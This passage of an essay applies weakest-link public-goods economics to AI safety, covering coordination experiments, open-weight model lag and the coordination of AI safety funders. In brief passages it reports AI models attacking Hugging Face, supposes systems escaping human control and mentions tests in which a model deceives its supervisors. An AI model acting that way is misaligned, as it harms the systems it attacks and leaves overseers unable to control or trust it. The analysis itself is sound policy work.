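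Fixed pairs did much better with the same payoffs, as 90% of their members reached the highest effort within seven rounds. High effort is less risky in a pair because it depends on only one other person. If the other players will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 when they all choose 7, and $0.60 less when any of them chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50% confident in one person. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of 14 people.

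Pairs whose members changed every round showed no clear trend, so playing repeatedly with the same partner mattered as well as group size. A player with a fixed partner can show what they intend by choosing high effort for a round or two, at a small loss.

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments that followed. Several teams reproduced the collapse, but others found many ways to prevent it. Groups did better when members could talk, when effort cost less, when success paid more, and when a group started small and newcomers learned of its record before joining. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in experiments and outside them. The evidence supports this well for experiments, but whether it holds outside them depends on how closely the favorable conditions resemble real life.

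Weakest-link goods are harder to supply when nobody knows how much effort is enough, which is very common in real life. In an experiment in Vienna, students in groups of ten had 20 tokens each, and under the weakest-link rule every member lost €15 unless all ten gave at least a threshold amount. When the students knew that the threshold was 15, nine out of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 10 and 20, the average chance of success was 15%, and when they knew it was between 14 and 16, the chance was 46%. Under the sum rule, uncertainty made no significant difference, because generous members could make up for the others.

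Average contributions hardly changed. A small minority who gave little or nothing did most of the damage, and four groups in ten were certain to fail because at least one member gave less than 10.

Those results came after the students had made non-binding pledges. In an earlier round without pledges, only 30% of weakest-link groups reached the known threshold, compared with 90% in the round with pledges. With the wide range, the average chance of reaching the threshold rose only from 2% to 15%. The round with pledges always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although the students got no feedback between rounds. The students mostly kept their pledges, whereas in earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, which used the sum rule with an uncertain threshold, people gave only about half of what they had pledged.

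Like the successful groups, the leading AI developers are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and can talk. They could begin an agreement among three or four and admit others once it had a track record. But they can't see each other's efforts after every round, and a catastrophe may come without earlier rounds to learn from. They also don't know the threshold. An agreed standard, such as a set of tests that every model must pass before release, would give them a definite number to meet. The Vienna results suggest that they would then be much more likely to meet it, but the number might be wrong, and all of them could comply with a standard that is too low.

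Developers also know more about their own costs than about anyone else's. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when parties know only their own costs, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient. A laboratory that suspects safety is expensive for a rival has a reason to limit its own safety effort, even if the rival would have matched a greater one.

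### Helping the weakest party

Under the weakest-link rule, a party that wants more safety than it is getting may do better to spend money on someone else's link than on its own. In the example, if B gives A tools that halve A's cost of effort, A's ratio rises from 9 to 18. B now has the lower ratio, and the two can sustain 3 units each. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 67% to 75%. B's payoff rises from 8.7 to 9, so it would pay up to a third of a unit to provide the tools even if it cared nothing about A.

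Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested the idea with 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair had a rich player and a poor player, who each divided their money between private consumption and a public good whose level was the lower of their two contributions. When the rich player had 8.25 units and the poor player 1.75, the best they could do without aid was to contribute 1 each, for payoffs of 19 and 9. If the rich player first gave the poor player 3 units, more than a third of its wealth, they could contribute 3 each and raise their payoffs to 27 and 25.

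In the model behind the experiment, where players can divide money as finely as they like, the rich player benefits from giving money to the poor one only if the poor one has less than 40% of their combined wealth. Otherwise the poor player already contributes enough that raising the level of the good further isn't worth the cost to the rich player.

Aid can be money or a direct contribution to the recipient's share of the public good. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compared the two in theory and, according to Lei and colleagues, found that money can be better for both donor and recipient when they are equally efficient at producing the good. For the amounts in the New Zealand experiment, theory predicted no difference, because a recipient who gets a direct contribution can spend less of its own money on the good.

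The experiment did find a difference between money and aid in kind. With a moderate gap in wealth (6.25 against 3.75), money worked better, with an average level of 2.42 compared with 2.20 for aid in kind. With the large gap, aid in kind worked better, at 2.77 compared with 2.46. All four averages fell short of the predicted 3. When the players were fairly similar, money reduced the effort they wasted by contributing unequal amounts. When the recipient was very poor, aid in kind kept it from consuming too much of the gift. Donors preferred aid in kind in both situations, although with the moderate gap this wasn't always in their interest.

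The main danger when one AI developer gives money to another with weak safeguards is that the recipient could spend it on a larger model, which would help it compete with the donor and might increase the risk. Tested filters, methods for checking a model before release, and warnings about newly discovered flaws are harder to divert. Even these free up money if the recipient would have paid for them itself, so they do the most good when it would otherwise have gone without them.

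The same reasoning applies to countries. A government that worries another country is too lax can offer to train that country's inspectors or share its own evaluation methods. This helps if the other country lacks money or expertise, but does little if its government could afford precautions and doesn't want them, because in Varian's terms the problem is then a low v rather than a high c.

### Does the least careful developer set the level?

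Open-weight models are the obvious candidates for a weakest link because anyone can download their weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that users can then remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. If an open-weight model were as capable as the best closed ones, a criminal could use it instead, and the filters on closed models would do little to prevent misuse.

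Open-weight models are still somewhat behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the lag behind the most capable models may be longer.

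How far open-weight models lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Hacking matters more for misuse, and there Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The least careful developer therefore determines the level of protection against misuse, after a delay. A careful company that puts a new ability behind good filters gives the world a few months of protection. AISI describes this gap as advance notice of when an ability will be available without such protection.

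The value of the notice depends on how people use it. Suppose a new model can find a kind of software flaw that defenders need nine months to fix. Without filters anywhere, the world is exposed for nine months. With perfect filters on closed models, a six-month gap cuts the exposure to three months, and a three-month gap cuts it to six. A six-month gap would remove the exposure if defenders needed only six months, but the filters would only postpone the danger if defenders did nothing. The careful company's effort would be wasted under a strict minimum, whereas here it can help if someone else uses the time.

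A developer that releases its weights may still take other precautions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training before the release, because it didn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what closed models already offered. A version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the company's test tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Maier calls this a modest reduction and notes that the score is still high. But because the precaution is in the weights themselves, a user can't undo it as easily as switching off a filter.

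The least careful developer may determine the level of protection against misuse, but for misalignment the most important link may be the most advanced developer, for a few months at a time. If only the most capable systems can escape human control, the danger arises first at the leading company. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, a leader with a large safety staff. A less careful company three months behind becomes the weak point when its own models reach the same level, unless the leaders have by then found alignment methods it can copy or defences that work against its systems.

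### Where the analogy breaks

Software defenders can build something like the private wall that Brooks describes on Anarchia by repairing their own systems. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) suggests that more people and resources went into repairs after a wave of disclosed security flaws in October 2026. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign of "the system working".

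Repairs take time, however. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Easier attacks can change how much defenders need to do. In a version of Varian's model with an attacker, a defender whose costs are low relative to what is at stake needs to do only enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker's costs are even lower relative to the prize, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks still continue.

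Brooks adds that if one islander cares very little about flooding, a private wall for the other can be better overall than a single dyke whose height both must accept. By the same argument, a treaty that needs every country's consent may produce a standard so low that the careful countries would do better to work on defending themselves. This is plausible for hacking, but in an engineered pandemic a country can hardly protect itself alone, so even a weak common standard may be worth having.

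Laboratories' efforts also don't combine exactly as a minimum. If each laboratory could independently cause a catastrophe, the product rule is closer to the truth, because the world is safe only if none of them does. Suppose B's rival has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the weakest-link rule, B would cut its effort from 3 units to 1 to match its rival's. Under the product rule, B would cut its effort only to about 1.8, because that effort still matters in the half of cases where the rival causes no harm. A careless rival therefore gives a laboratory a reason to do less, but a much weaker one than the weakest-link rule implies.

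The biggest difference between AI development and both Varian's model and the experiments is competition. In the model and the experiments, nobody profits from being the weakest link. When both laboratories are at 2 units, A loses half a unit of payoff by dropping to 1, and B loses 1.7. But an AI developer that skips a month of testing may win customers from its rivals. If that lead is worth more than half a unit to A, A will drop to 1 even if it is sure that B would stay at 2. B will then drop to 1 as well, and the agreement at 2 units will fail even though both laboratories preferred it to both being at 1.

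Public commitments and shared test results could help a lot when developers neglect safety mainly because they doubt that others will do their part. But these measures don't remove the reward for cutting corners to get ahead. If that reward is the main problem, somebody has to make cutting corners unprofitable, for instance through inspections with penalties, or by having large customers refuse to buy models that haven't passed the agreed tests.

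## Do funders of complementary AI safety work free-ride on one another?

A foundation has less reason to free-ride than a developer does, because doing less for safety wins it no customers and only frees money for other causes. How tempted it is depends mostly on where other funders' money goes. One funder's grant can replace another's if both fund the same route, but grants for different routes make each other more valuable. In that case, the main danger is that both funders wait or that both choose the same route.

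### Who funds what in 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year, and one organisation provides more than half of it. The table uses estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small funding platform, keeps up to date.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Technical safety, security, training, policy, other catastrophic risks |
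| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Defences against biological and computer attacks, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly what its wealthy clients choose with its advice |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
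| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk from AI, including efforts to restrict it |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Whatever its evaluators recommend |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | Academic research, new projects, people changing careers |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money may appear twice, because some funders give through others. Some of the funders also share donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the other $34 million. Both men also give to Lightcone Commons.

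The 2026 figures are partly guesses. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its work, including animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's public list of grants is incomplete. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

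None of these figures divides the money among alignment, misuse and governance. The closest split is between AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity includes natural pandemics as well as misuse of AI. Coefficient committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, less than a fifth of what it gave to AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86% of that fund's money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, based on a brief look at each grantee's website. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants going back to 2007, tags grants by cause, but an AI assigned most of the tags and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. So funders spend several times as much on AI as on biosecurity, but any percentage for alignment or governance alone would be a guess.

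Company and government money is even harder to add up, and the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several foundations. The US government's AI Forge programme offers universities about $1.5 million per project for interpretability and control research. On governance, Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which is more than SFF gave to all its causes in 2025.

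Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the company's November listing price, that 80% is worth $112 billion, about 60 times the 2026 total in the table. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges aren't legally binding, the founders haven't chosen recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. If a tenth of the money went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient spends now.

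Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*), so it can't do much for AI legislation. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described the next wave of safety money as depending on two stock market listings. A fall in the price of AI shares would therefore shrink many donors' budgets at once, much as a single event can defeat several safeguards.

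### A game with two funders

Suppose two funders, A and B, have 100 each. Closing each of two routes costs 100, and the world is safe only if both are closed. Each funder values safety at 150, meaning it would give up 150 of spending on its other causes to get it. The table shows each funder's gain or loss, with A's first.

| | B funds route 1 | B funds route 2 | B funds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
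| A funds route 1 | −100, −100 | 50, 50 | −100, 0 |
| A funds route 2 | 50, 50 | −100, −100 | −100, 0 |
| A funds neither | 0, −100 | 0, −100 | 0, 0 |

If A pays to close one route and B pays to close the other, neither can do better by changing its decision alone. The same is true if neither funds anything, because a single grant would be wasted. In that second case neither is free-riding, since each would gladly pay if it expected the other to close the remaining route.

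A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will fund the other route before paying 100, since 150 × ⅔ = 100. Knowing that B will fund one of the routes isn't enough if A has no idea which. A then has an even chance of choosing the other route, and paying loses 25 on average. A public announcement solves this problem, because once B knows that A has paid for route 1, B gains 50 by paying for route 2. A can therefore safely go first.

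Now suppose only one route needs closing. Whoever pays gains 50 and the other gains 150 without paying, so each wants the other to pay. Paying first is now a disadvantage, and a funder does best by convincing the other that it will never pay. If they can't communicate and neither has an obvious duty to pay, one equilibrium is for each to pay with a probability of one-third, which makes paying and not paying equally good for the other. There is then a 44% chance that nobody pays, even though either funder would rather bear the whole cost than leave the route open.

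Free-riding of this kind requires the funders to care about different things. If A's next-best use of 100 is malaria nets and B's is animal welfare, each would prefer that the other pay for the AI safety work. If they agreed about every cause, neither would mind who paid, and they would only need to avoid both paying for the same work.

Under the product rule, a single grant has some value on its own, so there is less risk that both funders wait. Suppose each route has a survival probability of 0.5 if unfunded and 1 if funded. The first grant then raises overall survival by 25 percentage points and the second by 50. If each funder would pay 300 to go from certain catastrophe to certain survival, the first grant is worth 75 to it, which is less than the grant costs, and the second is worth 150, which is more. Both funders may therefore still wait for each other. If each would pay 500, the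 first grant is worth 125, which exceeds its cost, so each funder pays whatever the other does. Funders who value safety highly therefore have less need for an agreement.

### When one grant replaces another

*Crowding out* happens when one funder's grant causes another to give less to the same work. Suppose Coefficient plans to bring a laboratory's budget up to $10 million. If a smaller donor gives the laboratory $3 million, Coefficient gives $3 million less and has that money for other grants. The laboratory's budget is $10 million either way, and the donor has in effect paid for Coefficient's next-best grant. That may still be a good result if the next-best grant is for another AI route. If it is for a cause the donor doesn't care about, the donor has achieved nothing by its own standards.

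Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that the organisation can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants its main backer makes. One reason is that the backer isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations. The advantage shrinks as the backer becomes more likely to fund a project anyway. If a project is four times as cost-effective as the last grant, but there is an even chance that the backer would have funded it, an outside dollar is worth 2.5 times as much as one of the backer's last dollars, not four. The estimate also comes from an organisation that is recruiting donors.

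A shortage of staff at Coefficient Giving may limit crowding out. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on what it does, so it will miss some good projects that it could afford to fund. A donor who funds one of those isn't replacing Coefficient's money. A donor who investigates and funds a project that Coefficient was about to fund saves it staff time as well as money.

Between routes the effect runs the other way. Because the routes are complements, one funder's grant can lead another to give more.

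Expected donations can also crowd out current ones, because a foundation might wait for Anthropic's founders to pay. Coefficient says it is instead spending faster, partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to have time to hire and plan so they can use large sums well. Most of the other funders in the table are also giving more in 2026 than in 2025. This suggests that free-riding isn't widespread, but it is only weak evidence that the funders' grants encourage one another, since they have all been reacting to the same rapid progress in AI.

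### Do warning signs do more good than some safety work?

AI companies will pay for some safety work without any help, because customers don't want products that leak data or attack other firms' computers. The attack on Hugging Face in July strengthened this incentive. A philanthropist who pays for the same kind of work may be saving the companies money. Philanthropy is less likely to replace company spending on work that no company has a commercial reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research with no early use in products, methods for verifying a treaty, or campaigns for stricter laws. However, companies may respond to such campaigns by spending more on lobbying.

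A version of the argument also covers governments and the public, who pay attention to AI risk when something visibly goes wrong. Safety work that prevents small accidents also removes the warnings that would have led others to act, so it may displace as much effort as it adds.

Suppose a safety project directly cuts the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, and also cuts the chance of a serious but limited incident from 50% to 30%. If such an incident would have prompted companies and governments to cut the chance of catastrophe by ten points, the project displaces 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of that reduction. Its net benefit is then two points, half of its direct effect. The project would have no net effect on the chance of catastrophe if the response to an incident would have cut that chance by 20 points.

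That is a lot to expect, because governments may respond to an incident with a badly drafted law, and a company may fix the symptom that people noticed but not its cause. The incident can also hurt people. The argument no longer applies once AI systems can permanently escape human control, because the next failure may be the catastrophe. Nobody knows when AI systems will reach that point. Some who make the argument accept this limit and want strong controls in place from then on.

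Warnings can also come from laboratory tests. If testers publish evidence that a model tries to deceive its supervisors, governments learn much of what they would learn from an accident, at far less risk. The argument is a decent reason to fund such tests and to make companies report near misses, but a poor reason to withhold money from safeguards.

### Who gets the credit?

Funders often judge a grant by asking what would have happened without it. When two grants are both necessary, this gives each funder credit for the whole result. Suppose that closing both routes would save 300 lives, and that either funder could save 200 lives by spending the same money on something else. Each is correct that the 300 lives would be lost without its grant. Since 300 is more than 200, both choose AI safety. Together they save 300 lives, when they could have saved 400 elsewhere.

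In 2019 the researcher Nuño Sempere argued that people who compare charities should instead use *Shapley values*, a method of sharing credit that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953. Each party's credit is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could have joined. When two grants are both necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds 300 lives, so each funder gets credit for 150. That is less than 200, so both funders would correctly choose the other cause.

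The method also fixes the opposite mistake of giving funders too little credit. If two funders each pay for a grant that would have closed a route on its own, the usual test gives neither any credit, because the other's grant would have closed the route anyway. Shapley values again give each funder half the credit.

A funder who relies on Shapley values can also make mistakes. If A has already paid and can't get the money back, B can save 300 lives with its 100 and should do so, even though its share of the credit is only 150. The usual test is right for a funder who knows what the others have done. Shapley values are better for a group that is still deciding, or for comparing funders' records afterwards.

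Each funder's share of the credit also depends on which parties one counts. If a laboratory has to adopt the technique before it saves any lives, the laboratory is a third necessary party and each funder's share falls to 100 lives. Counting only the two funders, each gets half the credit even if one gave 180 and the other 20, as long as both sums were needed. The smaller funder then looks nine times as cost-effective.

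Funders can easily double count results. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new AI safety organisations, reports $500 million in "follow-on funding raised", according to Manifund. If Halcyon and the later funders each take full credit for everything those organisations achieve, they count the same success several times, and each may overestimate what its next grant will do.

### How people choose among several public goods

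Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, in *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, put 240 people, mostly students, into 60 groups of four whose members couldn't talk to one another. In each of 12 rounds, each group's members had 220 tokens in total and eight projects to choose from, four of them better than the rest. A project needed 132 tokens to succeed, so a group could fund only one, and members lost any tokens they gave to a project that fell short.

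When all four members had 55 tokens and each gave 33 to the same one of the better projects, each earned 206 points, compared with 110 if nobody gave anything. Even so, groups with equal wealth and identical preferences succeeded in only 50% of rounds. The rate was 34% when wealth was equal but each member had a slightly different favourite, 54% when members differed only in wealth, and 57% when they differed in both. There were only 15 groups of each kind, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

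The groups that differed in both respects coordinated easily by funding the richest member's favourite project, which they did in 96% of their successful rounds. The other three members leaned towards it in the first round, before they had seen what the richest member would do. The richest members didn't free-ride. In the groups that succeeded most often, a member with ten more tokens than another gave about nine more.

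Groups formed habits early and kept them. Nine of the 60 groups never succeeded, 49 funded the same project every time they succeeded, and only two switched projects. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that having several projects to choose from made coordination harder than having one, unless one project was clearly the best.

Following the richest member works when a group can afford only one project, but it is a bad rule when two routes both have to be closed. In the two-funder game, it sends both grants to the same route, and each funder loses 100. Small donors who copy Coefficient's choices could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. When routes are complementary, they would do better to look at what the largest funder has left out. A field that begins with one kind of work may also stay with it after another has become more urgent.

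### Agreements between funders

A shared plan is the cheapest remedy. It is enough in the two-route game, because once A and B agree who takes which route, neither gains by backing out. With a single route, the hard part is reaching agreement, since each wants the other to pay. Coefficient Giving has run a call for proposals in which applicants could let it share their materials with more than 20 other philanthropists. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of projects that any funder can search. Grantees can also plan together. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity.

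The drawback of a shared list is that funders may all miss what it omits. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, but most depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. If those advisers overlook a route, nearly all the funders will miss it too.

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to pay if others do. In the game, A can promise 100 for route 1 if B pays for route 2. A then risks nothing, and B can pay without worrying that route 1 will stay open. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, Tallinn offered it $10 million if other funders also gave $10 million. The other pledges on the launch list totaled about $14 million, but nobody can tell how many of them the condition attracted.

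Such a pledge works only if people believe the condition. Had the others given just $6 million, Tallinn would have had to withhold money from projects he thought worthwhile, or pay anyway and show that his next condition could be ignored. People must also believe the promise to pay. Non-binding pledges helped the students in Vienna, but a funder in the two-route game needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will contribute. If a funder thinks the money that Anthropic's founders have revocably pledged has only an even chance of reaching AI safety, they shouldn't start a project that is useless without it.

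Matching lowers the price of giving. SFF has announced a prize for AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security with independent supervision. Tallinn will put in at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. Every two dollars from others therefore adds three dollars to the prize, until they have given $10 million and the prize reaches $20 million.

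Matching can draw money away from better uses. A donor who had planned to spend $10 million on DNA screening gains by switching to the inspections, where Tallinn would add $5 million, as long as a dollar of inspections does more than two-thirds as much good as a dollar of screening. But if it does less good than screening, and Tallinn would otherwise have spent the $5 million on something as good as screening, the two of them have moved $15 million to a worse use. Anthropic's scheme for its staff avoids this problem because the company gives up to three shares for every one an employee pledges, whatever charity the employee prefers. For the same reason, the scheme does nothing to fill gaps.

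When funders divide the labour, each takes responsibility for part of the field and can specialise in it. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with money to run them. Astralis works mainly on Asia and Europe. This arrangement is weakest when tasks fall between two funders' areas or when a funder stops. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. BlueDot didn't begin making small grants on a large scale until 2026. To find work that nobody has taken on, Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to choose among critical problems "that no one owns".

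### Pooled funds and independent judgement

A pooled fund coordinates donors most closely, because one body decides how to spend all their money. This removes the risk that they choose the same route by accident, and they no longer have to argue over who pays for which project. Such a fund can also cover several routes at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth over $5 million in total, from calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Pooling also has ordinary drawbacks, such as fees and delays. Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of its grants, and it had still not published the results of its first round by 1 November, about a week after the recommendations were due.

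A larger drawback of pooling money is that funders no longer judge projects independently. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, three funders deciding independently will all reject it only 2.7% of the time. If they pool their money behind one committee with the same error rate, the committee will reject it 30% of the time. This matters most for unusual ideas and for routes whose dangers are hard to prove.

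The comparison reverses for harmful projects. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving one, the project has a 27% chance of getting money from at least one of three separate funders, compared with 10% from a single committee. Pooling is therefore more attractive for grants that could do damage, such as research that might help attackers or campaigns that might turn the public against all regulation. SFF has tried an intermediate approach, in which it now asks a panel of outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants but doesn't let the panel veto them.

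Separate funds may not judge projects independently. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. The calculation above would then be too optimistic, because a project that one fund rejects is more likely to be rejected by the other.

Money from AI companies raises a similar concern, because grantees may hesitate to criticise a firm whose shares fund their salaries. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in AI businesses, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in the policies it supports. Relying on one donor is risky even when that donor is honest and well informed. The director of one animal research charity said in *Anthropic's record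 IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

Funders who share a common system can keep some independence by leaving part of their money outside it. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve quick grants without waiting for the main round. Lightcone Commons also lets invited grantmakers fund a project immediately, then deducts the money from whatever the project receives in the next round. Funders could agree on who covers which route with most of their money and let individuals spend the rest as they like. With as many individuals as SFF has, a project the plan missed would have about 40 chances of finding a supporter.
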